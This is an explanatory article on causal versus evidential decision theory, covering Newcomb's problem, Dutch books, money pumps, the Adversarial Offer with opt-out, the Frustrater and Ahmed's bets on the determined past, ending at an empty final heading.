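# Money pumps and adversarial offers against causal decision theory

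## Decision theories, predictors and Dutch books

According to causal decision theory, a rational agent should judge an act only by what it would cause. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, it is the prevailing view among those who distinguish it from evidential decision theory. Critics have since constructed bets that an agent following the theory willingly accepts, but that lose it money to someone who can predict its choices, even imperfectly. They take these losses as evidence that the theory is wrong, while its defenders doubt that the bets are possible or that losing them would be irrational.

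### Expected utility

An agent choosing under uncertainty has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, and utilities, which are numbers that measure how much it wants each possible outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The examples below assume that utility is linear in dollars, meaning that each extra dollar adds the same utility, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 to the agent.

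The probabilities used to weight an act's possible outcomes must depend on the act. The Stanford entry gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He ignores the fact that studying raises the probability of passing. An act can bear on a probability in two ways. It can influence the outcome, as studying does, or it can merely be evidence about the outcome. For example, when a coin's bias is unknown, one toss landing heads is evidence that the next will land heads, but it doesn't cause the next toss to do so.

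### Newcomb's problem

In most decisions the distinction makes no difference. The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which it does, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this.

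| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let K stand for a state of the world that the act cannot affect, here the content of the prediction, and let u(A, K) be the utility of doing act A in state K. Evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an act using credences conditional on performing it:

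V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the agent's credences about the states as they stand, without revising them in light of the act:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, works the evidential formula through for a small-stakes version with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. With Newcomb's original sums and the same predictor, the evidential reckoning is:

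- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

An evidential agent takes one box. It would do so even with a poor predictor, because taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Let p be the agent's credence that the predictor expected one-boxing. Under causal decision theory, the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000 × p. Both boxes are worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is, as in each column of the table. The predictor's accuracy does not affect this difference, so even if she never errs, a causal theorist will maintain that an agent who takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000 would have got $1,001,000 by taking both.

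This result depends on using only states that the act cannot affect. Suppose the states were "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Then unconditional credences would also yield $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. But these states violate the restriction, because once the prediction has been made, the agent's act determines whether it is right. The philosopher David Lewis addressed this problem in 1981 by allowing as states only complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts.

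Gallow defends the causal verdict with a story in which the agent chooses on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, who can see inside the boxes. Whatever Oliver sees, he will beg the agent to choose the option that is better in every state, and an evidential agent will refuse, knowing that his advice is sound. Medical cases also support the causal verdict. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a world in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent who would enjoy smoking abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent aware of its own craving already has this evidence, so smoking adds none, but critics doubt that this reply works for every agent.

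Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were selecting its decision procedure's output wherever that procedure is computed, including inside a predictor. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction is based on a model of that procedure. It smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion contains no such model.

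### Dutch books and money pumps

Intuitions about Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion were unlikely to settle the matter by themselves. But decision theorists could already argue that an agent is irrational without relying on such intuitions, by showing that the agent would hand over money for nothing.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also a credence of 0.6 that it will not. At those credences, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it does not. If the agent buys both for $1.20, exactly one pays, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. The loss is possible because the credences sum to 1.2, while the axioms of probability require them to sum to 1.

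The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey. By the Dutch book theorem, if an agent's betting prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to an agent whose prices obey the axioms. The argument needs something like this converse, because it would be odd to fault an agent for a weakness that nobody could avoid.

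A diachronic Dutch book spreads the bets over time. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with three wagers. The agent pays 2 cents for a side bet on some event. It also sells the bookmaker a bet on a further claim for 50 cents, with the sale cancelled if the event does not happen. If the event happens, the side bet pays 10 cents, and the agent, now more confident of the claim, buys back the bet it sold for 60 cents. It gains 8 cents on the side bet and loses 10 on the buyback. If the event does not happen, the agent loses the 2 cents it paid for the side bet. It loses 2 cents either way because the price it set in advance differs from the price it accepts later.

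Money pumps apply the same kind of argument to preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) includes the earliest example, from 1955, in which a dean has three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is so large. The dean charges $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B and $20 to swap B for A. The candidate ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then offer the same trades again.

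An agent who foresaw all three offers would stop after the first swap. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality either. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole arrangement in advance and that the exploiter not rely on information the agent lacks. One version in *Money-Pump Arguments* works on an agent with foresight because the payment comes first. The agent, holding A, may pay a small sum to keep A and end the sequence. If it declines, it may swap A for B. If it declines that as well, it chooses between A and C. At the last step it would take C, which it prefers to A. At the middle step the choice is therefore between B and C, and it would take B. So at the first step it must either pay to keep A or end up with B, and it pays. It pays because it looks ahead, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

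These arguments were first used to defend expected utility theory. Ramsey's line of argument supports the rule that credences should behave as probabilities. Money pumps support the axioms on preference from which expected utility theory follows. One of these is transitivity, which requires an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, to rank A at least as high as C. Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for three of the four axioms and something close to one for the fourth. Causal and evidential theorists both maximize expected utility and disagree only about which probabilities to use. If a scheme could take money from agents who follow causal decision theory, causal theorists would therefore face the same kind of argument that they may have used to justify expected utility theory.

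### Death in Damascus

The schemes against CDT descend from a case that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, in one of the papers that founded the theory. They adapted an old tale. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) dates versions of it to the ninth century or earlier. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells the man that he will come for him the next day. The man can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. The man knows all this.

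Count survival as 1 and death as 0, and let q be the man's credence that the book says Damascus. For a causal agent, going to Aleppo is worth q and staying in Damascus is worth 1 − q. If q starts at 0.6, Aleppo looks better, by 0.6 to 0.4. But as he becomes confident that he will go to Aleppo, he gains evidence that the book says Aleppo. If the predictions are 90% reliable, q falls to 0.1 and Damascus looks better, by 0.9 to 0.1. If he then resolves to stay, q rises to 0.9 and Aleppo looks better again, so whichever city he settles on, he has reason to prefer the other.

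Newcomb's problem has no such instability. A causal agent who grows sure of taking both boxes also grows sure that the opaque box is empty, but taking both still looks $1,000 better than taking one. An evidential agent in Damascus doesn't face the instability either, because each city offers it a 10% chance of survival and it is indifferent between them. Reed Richter used unstable cases against CDT in the 1980s, whereas Armendt considers the instability an interesting feature of deliberation and not a difficulty for the theory.

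Death in Damascus cannot show that a causal agent does worse than anyone else. The man has no safe option, and if he simply picks a city, he will very probably die there, whatever theory he follows. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) relate the story to their own case against CDT, but note that it was not designed to produce a financial loss. To produce one, a critic has to keep the predictor who works against whatever choice she foresees, put prices on the options, and let the agent decline them all while paying nothing.

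### Why Newcomb's problem did not settle the dispute

Nozick reported that the people he asked about Newcomb's problem "seem to divide almost evenly", with many on each side thinking the other side silly. When Martin Gardner presented the problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, readers who wrote in favored one box by 5 to 2, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one.

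One-boxers can point to their results. With a 90% reliable predictor, they average $900,000, while two-boxers average $101,000. Causal theorists answer this challenge, known as "Why ain'cha rich?", by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality and that the causal agent makes the best of a situation it can no longer change. Earning less does not by itself refute their theory because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer concede, one can always invent a problem that pays agents simply for using some rival theory, so no theory can earn the most in every case.

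The causal agent's result in Newcomb's problem is also not very damaging by the standards of a Dutch book. The agent starts with nothing at stake and leaves with at least $1,000. It can foresee that the opaque box will be empty, so it would not pay more than $1,000 to play. It misses a fortune, but it never agrees to lose money. Gustafsson makes a similar distinction at the end of *Money-Pump Arguments*, where he treats exploitability as a sign of irrationality, but not the mere forgoing of a sure benefit. Even an agent with impeccable preferences must forgo some sure benefit if it faces an endless series of ever larger offers and loses everything by never stopping, because wherever it stops, a larger offer was still to come.

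Someone who thinks one-boxing is rational might still follow CDT in daily life because they expect never to be offered a box that may contain a million dollars. That reason is weaker if a causal agent will pay to play a game that it could decline for free and that loses it money on average, because anyone who can predict the agent well enough then has an incentive to set up the game.

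## The Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. If she predicted he would buy box 1, only box 2 holds money, and if she predicted he would buy neither, both do. Her predictions are right 75% of the time whatever he chooses, and both of them know this and the rules. The buyer has no coin or other randomizing device whose outcome she cannot predict, an assumption that some causal theorists dispute.

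The table gives the buyer's net result in each case.

| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the buyer buys a box, that box is empty unless the seller mispredicted him. It makes no difference how she went wrong, because the box he bought holds $3 whether she expected him to buy the other one or neither. She therefore takes in $1 on every sale and hands over $3 in a quarter of them, for an expected gain of:

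$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

The buyer loses 25 cents on average, although he could have kept his dollar.

In the version described so far, the seller knows her own prediction and the buyer does not, so she seems to break Gustafsson's rule that an exploiter must not rely on information the agent lacks. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by having a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and pass them to the seller. She never looks inside, so she knows no more about the contents than the buyer does, and her expected gain is the same.

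### Why a causal buyer accepts

Let p₁ be the buyer's credence that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, p₂ his credence that she predicted box 2, and p₀ his credence that she predicted neither. Box 1 holds money if she predicted box 2 or neither, and box 2 holds money if she predicted box 1 or neither. He cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so CDT values the two purchases as follows:

- Box 1: (p₀ + p₂) × $3 − $1
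- Box 2: (p₀ + p₁) × $3 − $1

The two probabilities in brackets add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂. Since the three credences sum to 1, this equals 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one of the two probabilities is therefore at least 0.5, and the corresponding box has a causal value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Walking away is worth $0, so under CDT he should buy a box.

The proof places no restriction on what the buyer believes about the prediction. Some examples:

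| p₁ | p₂ | p₀ | Causal value of box 1 | Causal value of box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −$0.70 | $1.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

An evidential buyer asks instead how likely a box is to hold money given that he buys it. The answer is 25% for either box, so buying one is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and he declines. He probably leaves $3 in each box. If he is sure he will decline, he must think each box at least 75% likely to hold money, so buying one has a causal value of at least $1.25. A causal theorist can therefore say that he too passed up a better option.

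To see where the two calculations diverge, suppose the buyer is sure he will buy a box and thinks he is equally likely to choose either one. Suppose also that when the seller errs, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the other two options. Box 1 then has a 25% chance of holding money if he buys it and an 87.5% chance if he buys box 2. His unconditional credence that box 1 holds money is the average of these, 56.25%, so box 1 has a causal value of about $0.69. Most of that value comes from cases where he buys box 2 and so does not get what is in box 1.

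Two-boxing beats one-boxing in every column of the table for Newcomb's problem, but neither purchase here beats not buying in every column. The case for buying therefore depends entirely on weighting the columns by credences that don't vary with the act.

Some causal theorists reject the verdict for this reason. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who favors a version of CDT, objects in *More troublesome sequential choices* that the argument uses the credences the buyer had before he started deliberating. That version requires an option to maximize expected utility at the moment of choice. Neither buying a box nor declining does this, and Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right. His objection undermines the claim that a causal buyer should settle on a box, but it does not make declining the best option by causal standards, because the inequality holds whatever the buyer's credences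 are at any stage of deliberation.

### After the purchase

Once the buyer has paid for a box, his own purchase is evidence about what the seller predicted. Under CDT he can learn from this evidence like any other, but he can't use it in advance, when he is comparing the acts. He now thinks there is a 25% chance that his box holds $3, so he values it at 75 cents, as the seller does, although a moment earlier he valued it at $1.50 or more. He also thinks the box he didn't buy is at least 75% likely to hold $3, which makes it worth at least $2.25, and he could have bought it for the same $1.

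The buyer could foresee that he would regret the purchase, yet CDT recommended it. Before he paid, he already believed, as did the seller, that whichever box he chose would probably be empty. The only thing he learns afterward is which box he bought, whereas people often regret a purchase because they learn something about it that they could not have known. If the seller offers in advance to let him out of the game for a small fee, he will pay it, accepting a certain loss to avoid an expected one.

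### Repeated sales

On a single sale, the buyer has a one in four chance of coming out $2 ahead. The purchase was also a good one by his own causal calculation, so he may deny that the seller's average is the relevant one. But if the sale is repeated many times, he will probably lose money overall.

Each purchase loses him $1 with probability 0.75 and gains him $2 with probability 0.25. The mean is −$0.25 and the variance is 0.75 × 0.75² + 0.25 × 2.25² = 1.6875, so the standard deviation is about $1.30. If the seller's errors are independent from one sale to the next, the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of sales, but the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of that number.

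| Sales | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Buyer's chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.25 | $1.30 | 25% |
| 10 | $2.50 | $4.11 | 22% |
| 100 | $25 | $12.99 | about 3% |
| 1,000 | $250 | $41.08 | less than one in a million |

Over 100 sales, the causal expected values of the buyer's purchases add up to a gain of at least $50, but he can expect to lose $25 in total.

Remembering his losses does not help the buyer. Whatever he concludes from them about the next prediction, his credences in the three possible predictions must still sum to 1, so some box still has a causal value of $0.50 or more. If he notices that the seller has mostly been predicting box 1, box 2 looks worth buying, and a good predictor will foresee the switch. He also learns little from the losses, since he believed from the start that about three quarters of the boxes he bought would be empty. They would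 stop him from buying only if they changed his beliefs about what his choice can cause. For example, if he came to suspect that the seller was emptying the boxes after he chose, he would no longer treat their contents as beyond his influence, and under CDT he should keep his dollar.

Stuart Armstrong independently devised a nearly identical game with repetition built in. A player can say "zero", say "one" or leave. If the player says the digit a predictor expected, the player loses 1 unit of utility and faces the same choice again. If the player says the other digit, the player gains 3 and the game ends. Whatever the player's credences about the prediction, at least one digit has a causal value of at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. A causal player therefore never leaves, and loses 1 unit every round against a perfect predictor.

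An agent that judges its options by what it has actually earned can learn to decline. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider a simplified offer with two options. The safe one pays 0.5. The risky one pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise, so it pays nothing whenever the agent actually takes it. Their agent estimates its reward in each round and compares this estimate with the promises of rival hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Two rules constrain it:

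- Its estimates must not, on average and in the long run, exceed what it earns.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall ever further short of the promises in total.

The hypothesis "take the safe option and expect 0.5" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent must estimate its reward to be at least 0.5, and by the first rule it must also earn at least that much on average. This requires taking the safe option in a share of rounds that approaches 100%. However, a causal theorist cannot simply adopt this learning method, because Oesterheld and colleagues show that the same agent learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

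### The Frustrater and other related cases

Several people arrived at similar ideas around the same time. Abram Demski argues in his online post *Dutch-Booking CDT* that a bookmaker can exploit causal agents but cannot exploit evidential agents in the same way. The philosopher Arif Ahmed also argued that a sequence of choices can lead a causal agent to a loss it could have avoided. Of the cases that Oesterheld and Conitzer cite, the Frustrater is the most similar to the Adversarial Offer.

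In the Frustrater, a case from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*, an agent can take an envelope or one of two opaque boxes, A and B. The envelope contains $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate the agent has put a total of $100 in the boxes. If she predicted that the agent would take A, she put the $100 in B, and if she predicted B, she put it in A. If she predicted the envelope, she put $50 in each box. Because the boxes always contain $100 in total, their causal expected values sum to $100 whatever the agent's credences. At least one must therefore be worth $50 or more, so CDT never recommends the envelope. But if the predictor is 90% reliable, an agent who takes a box receives at most $10 on average. Spencer and Wells conclude that rationality requires taking the envelope.

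The proof has the same form as the one for the Adversarial Offer, where the boxes together hold at least $3 and cost $2 in total, so their causal values sum to at least $1. Both proofs require the two risky options together to be worth more than twice as much as the safe one. This condition can fail in one of Spencer and Wells's own examples. A commuter can take a ferry or either of two highways, one slightly faster than the ferry and the other much slower. He expects other commuters to reason as he does and crowd whichever highway he picks. If he thinks each highway is equally likely to be the slow one, under CDT he should take the ferry, because the possible delay outweighs the small time saving.

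An agent in the Frustrater never loses money. At worst, the agent leaves with nothing instead of $40, and such a forgone gain is weak evidence of exploitability, as in Newcomb's problem. The difference between a forgone gain and a loss is partly bookkeeping. If someone first gave the agent $40 and then charged $40 for either box, every final sum would be the same, but taking an empty box would count as a loss. The more important difference is the incentive to set up the game. The Frustrater's host has to put up the prize money and cannot make a profit, while the seller in the Adversarial Offer expects to profit from every causal buyer she finds.

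Both cases also weaken the causal reply to "Why ain'cha rich?", which is that the predictor gives one-boxers a fuller box. Spencer and Wells construct a variant, the Semi-Frustrater, where this reply is unavailable. One of two boxes contains $100, and the agent opens a box by pressing its button with either hand. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. The predictor puts the $100 in the box she expects the agent not to open, and she is 90% reliable about right-handed presses but only 50% reliable about left-handed ones. A right-handed press therefore yields 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15 on average, and a left-handed press yields $50. Yet whichever button the agent presses, and wherever the money is, using the right hand earns $5 more. Right-handers and left-handers always choose in a room containing exactly $105, so Spencer and Wells attribute the right-handers' poorer results to irrational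 choice. In the Adversarial Offer the amounts in the boxes do vary with the prediction, but a buyer who declines ends up with $0 whatever the seller predicted, and the causal buyer could have declined too.

Spencer and Wells nevertheless believe that an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They hold that causal expected utility can guide a choice only when the agent can be confident both of what he will do and that doing it maximizes causal expected utility. A two-boxer can be confident of both, but an agent in the Frustrater cannot, because that case is unstable in the same way as Death in Damascus. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer acknowledges that many causal theorists are unmoved by intuitions about the Frustrater, and he adds an earlier choice between two rooms so that he can argue from a general principle about preferences instead. In *Newcomb,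 Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer use a hybrid of the two problems to argue that it is difficult to defend both taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope in the Frustrater.

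## Sure loss and expected loss

The buyer's loss in the Adversarial Offer is an expected loss, and evidential and causal theorists disagree about which expectations should guide choice. Evidential theorists calculate an expected value of −$0.25, but on the causal calculation at least one box is worth buying. If a critic objects that the buyer could foresee the loss, a causal theorist can reply that the critic has assumed the evidential calculation without arguing for it.

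A sure loss is one that occurs however the world turns out, when an available alternative guaranteed a better result. An act that costs 20 cents in every state has an expected value of −$0.20 under both causal and evidential decision theory, because the probabilities no longer matter. For this reason, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a Dutch book, which guarantees a loss, arguably more convincing than an expected loss. The Adversarial Offer would guarantee the buyer a loss only if the seller predicted perfectly. To produce a sure loss with a predictor who is right 75% of the time, Oesterheld and Conitzer add a second decision. Other critics add an insurance bet on whether the predictor is right.

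### Paying to avoid the offer

Since the buyer regrets his purchase as soon as he has made it, the seller might offer to take the box back and return his dollar, minus a 10-cent fee. He now values the box at 75 cents, so he would accept the 90 cents and end up 10 cents poorer whatever the box held.

This scheme works only if the refund comes as a surprise. A buyer who knows about it in advance can foresee that he would return whichever box he bought and lose 10 cents for certain. Not buying costs nothing, so under CDT he buys neither box. Surprising him with the refund would break Gustafsson's rule that the agent must know the whole arrangement in advance.

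Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore put the payment first, as Gustafsson does in the money pump that works on agents with foresight. Their Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out takes three days:

- On Sunday, the seller predicts what the buyer will do on Tuesday and fills the boxes by the usual rule.
- On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her $0.20. She has not tried to predict his answer.
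- On Tuesday, if he has not paid, she offers him the two boxes for $1 each.

The buyer knows all this on Monday, but he cannot bind himself then to a course of action on Tuesday.

| What the buyer does | Net result |
|---|---|
| Pays on Monday | −$0.20 for certain |
| Declines on Monday and buys a box on Tuesday | −$1 or +$2, averaging −$0.25 |
| Declines both offers | $0 for certain |

On Monday the buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, though he may not know which. He can't make Tuesday's choice on Monday, so CDT treats it like any other uncertain event. Like the seller, he expects to lose 25 cents on the purchase, on average, so he pays 20 cents to avoid it. That 20 cents is a certain loss, and he could have avoided it by declining both offers. With a more reliable predictor, the seller could charge more. At 90% accuracy, for example, the buyer would expect to lose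 70 cents on Tuesday and would pay anything less than that to avoid it.

Whether he pays depends only on his using CDT on Tuesday. He would make the same calculation and pay if he followed EDT on Monday but knew that he would follow CDT the next day. If he knew instead that he would follow EDT on Tuesday, he would expect to decline the boxes and would keep his 20 cents, even if he followed CDT on Monday. Paying is thus a sensible precaution against Tuesday's purchase, and a causal theorist who defends that purchase has to explain why the buyer should pay to stop himself from making it. Schwarz can reject the argument here because he denies that buying a box is right by causal standards.

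A causal theorist might instead reply that a person's perspective legitimately changes over time. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem will scan the agent's brain at noon. Before noon, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to put the million in that box. After noon, it would prefer to take both. This is dynamic inconsistency, which means preferring in advance an action that one will later reject, without having learned anything unexpected. Most decision theorists do not consider this a flaw in CDT, because at noon the agent loses its influence over what is in the box. Evidential agents are similarly inconsistent when both boxes are transparent, because once they have seen the contents, their choice is no longer evidence about what the boxes contain.

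Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer cannot influence the boxes on either day, and he learns nothing about them overnight. He evaluates a purchase differently when it becomes his present choice. They add that defenders of dynamic inconsistency often argue that it does not lead to a Dutch book, whereas here it does. They also advise caution about judging a theory by sequences of choices, and whether losing money in this way is irrational is also disputed. But a causal theorist who dismisses all such sequences still has to deal with the original Adversarial Offer, which involves a single choice.

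### What the seller knows

If a third party makes the prediction and fills the boxes, the seller knows no more about their contents on Monday than the buyer does. This version therefore also answers the objection that this is not a true Dutch book because the seller knows more than the buyer. On Monday, both expect the seller to make 25 cents from Tuesday's game, so she would rather he turned down her offer to cancel it for 20 cents.

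The predictor's knowledge still affects what is in the boxes, but the buyer does not need that knowledge to avoid the loss, because he knows that declining both offers costs nothing whatever the boxes hold.

### Betting on the Past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a sure loss that involves only one decision and no predictor. In his draft *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy requires Suzie to choose between two bets on a proposition P. Bet 1 is a $1 stake at odds of 10 to 1, and Bet 2 is a $10 stake at odds of 1 to 10.

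| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

In the draft, Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand and so takes Bet 2. Suzie is a soft determinist. She believes that the past and the laws determine everything she does, and that she nevertheless acts freely.

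If Suzie takes Bet 1, the past did not determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out before she chooses.

Under CDT she should nevertheless take Bet 1. P concerns only what the world was like long ago, which she cannot affect, so her credence in it must be the same for both bets. Let p be that credence:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
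- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more in each column of the table, so it is worth $9 more whatever p is. The same kind of reasoning favors taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but here it leads Suzie to choose a certain loss of $1 over a certain gain of $1. Billy needs no special knowledge, so anyone could make the same offer repeatedly and collect a dollar each time from a person who takes Bet 1.

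The case is weaker than the opt-out in that Suzie has to take one of the bets, whereas the buyer could have declined everything. If she could refuse both bets, CDT would not always favor Bet 1, because once she was confident that she would take it, she would think P was false and would rather refuse.

The loss is also sure in a different sense. The opt-out fee is 20 cents in every state, but Bet 1 pays $10 in one column of the table. Suzie is certain that she will not take Bet 1 and win, yet CDT gives that outcome a weight of p. Causal theorists can therefore argue about whether the outcome should count, which leaves some of the room for disagreement that a sure loss was meant to remove.

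CDT counts the possible $10 win because of how the theory is usually understood to assess what would happen if an agent acted differently. Suppose that Suzie will lower her hand. On David Lewis's account, if she had raised it instead, the past would have been the same until shortly before she did so, when a small violation of the laws of nature would have made her hand go up. P would still have been true, so she would have won $10.

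The draft uses this account to argue against CDT. If Suzie can win Bet 1 only if the laws are violated, then Bet 1 is effectively a $1 bet at 10 to 1 that the laws will be violated in the next five minutes. Bet 2 is effectively a $10 bet at 1 to 10 that the laws will hold, and she is certain that they will.

Defenders of CDT may reply that this is just Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, where they already accept that two-boxers end up poorer. According to the draft, everyone who heard the example, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including the causal theorists, though they denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. This informal poll is weak evidence, but Nozick found people evenly split over Newcomb's problem. The draft adds that it would be eccentric to believe in an infallible predictor, whereas plenty of reasonable people are soft determinists.

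### Whether Suzie has a real choice

Some causal theorists doubt that decision theory applies to Suzie, since the past and the laws leave her only one possible act. *Causal Decision Theory is false* answers with a variant in which the laws make some combinations of act and past state probable but not certain. One bet has a 20% chance of winning $3 and an 80% chance of losing $1, averaging −$0.20. The other has an 80% chance of winning $1 and a 20% chance of losing $3, averaging +$0.20. Whatever the past state was, the bet with the negative average pays $2 more than the other, so CDT again recommends it. But the loss is now expected rather than sure, so a causal theorist can again dispute which expectation matters.

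James Joyce based a reply on this doubt for agents who are confident of determinism but not certain of it. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* reports Joyce's argument that such an agent faces a real choice only if determinism is false, so it should compare the bets on that assumption and take Bet 1. Kment objects with another pair of bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. The second loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone nearly certain of determinism should take the second bet to gain the dollar, which seems absurd.

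### What would have happened otherwise

Another reply disputes the claim that Bet 1 is a bet against the laws of nature. If determinism is true, standard accounts must say that, had Suzie chosen differently, either a law would have failed or the initial conditions of the universe would have been different. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2022) offers an account that avoids both. The general idea, also used in Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge*, is to imagine a choice that does not depend on its own causes and then work out what else would change. Schwarz examines the account in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* and is not convinced.

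Even if Gallow's account succeeds, it gives Suzie no reason to avoid the losing bet. It holds the distant past fixed, so her choice does not affect whether P is true, and Bet 1 is still $9 better either way. Kment draws the same conclusion about another account that holds both the past and the laws fixed. A causal theorist who adopts Gallow's account must therefore accept Bet 1 and explain why Bet 2 seems so clearly right.

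*Decision and foreknowledge* suggests the explanation that people confuse control over what they will believe with control over what is true, and that they can correct for this by taking the viewpoint of a better-informed onlooker. Suzie's choice determines whether she will believe P but does not affect whether P is true. A friend who knew whether P was true would favor Bet 1 either way, because with it she wins $10 instead of $1 if P is true and loses $1 instead of $10 if P is false.

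The test is less persuasive here than in Newcomb's problem, where an onlooker who sees a full box can hope that the predictor was wrong and the agent will take both. Here, a friend who knows that P is true and wishes Suzie would take Bet 1 also knows that the past and the laws make that impossible.

### Changing credences during deliberation

Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* responds to a related dilemma from Adam Elga. Elga considers an agent who is confident of a deterministic theory of physics and faces two problems. In the first, the agent bets for or against the theory. The second is a Newcomb problem in which the million dollars depends on whether the distant past leads to one-boxing according to that theory. Elga proves that, under certain assumptions, no single set of credences can make CDT recommend both betting on the theory and taking both boxes.

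Fusco denies that the agent must use the same credences in both problems. In deliberational versions of CDT, an agent updates on its own inclinations and decides only when they are stable. The prizes affect its inclinations, which are evidence about the past that produced them. An agent can therefore start both problems with the same credences but act on different credences in each.

This blocks Elga's proof, but it does not help Suzie, because Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 at every stage of deliberation. As she becomes confident that she will take Bet 1, she becomes confident that P is false. She then expects to lose $1 and believes Bet 2 would have cost her $10, so her decision is stable and she loses $1.

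### Holding the right facts fixed

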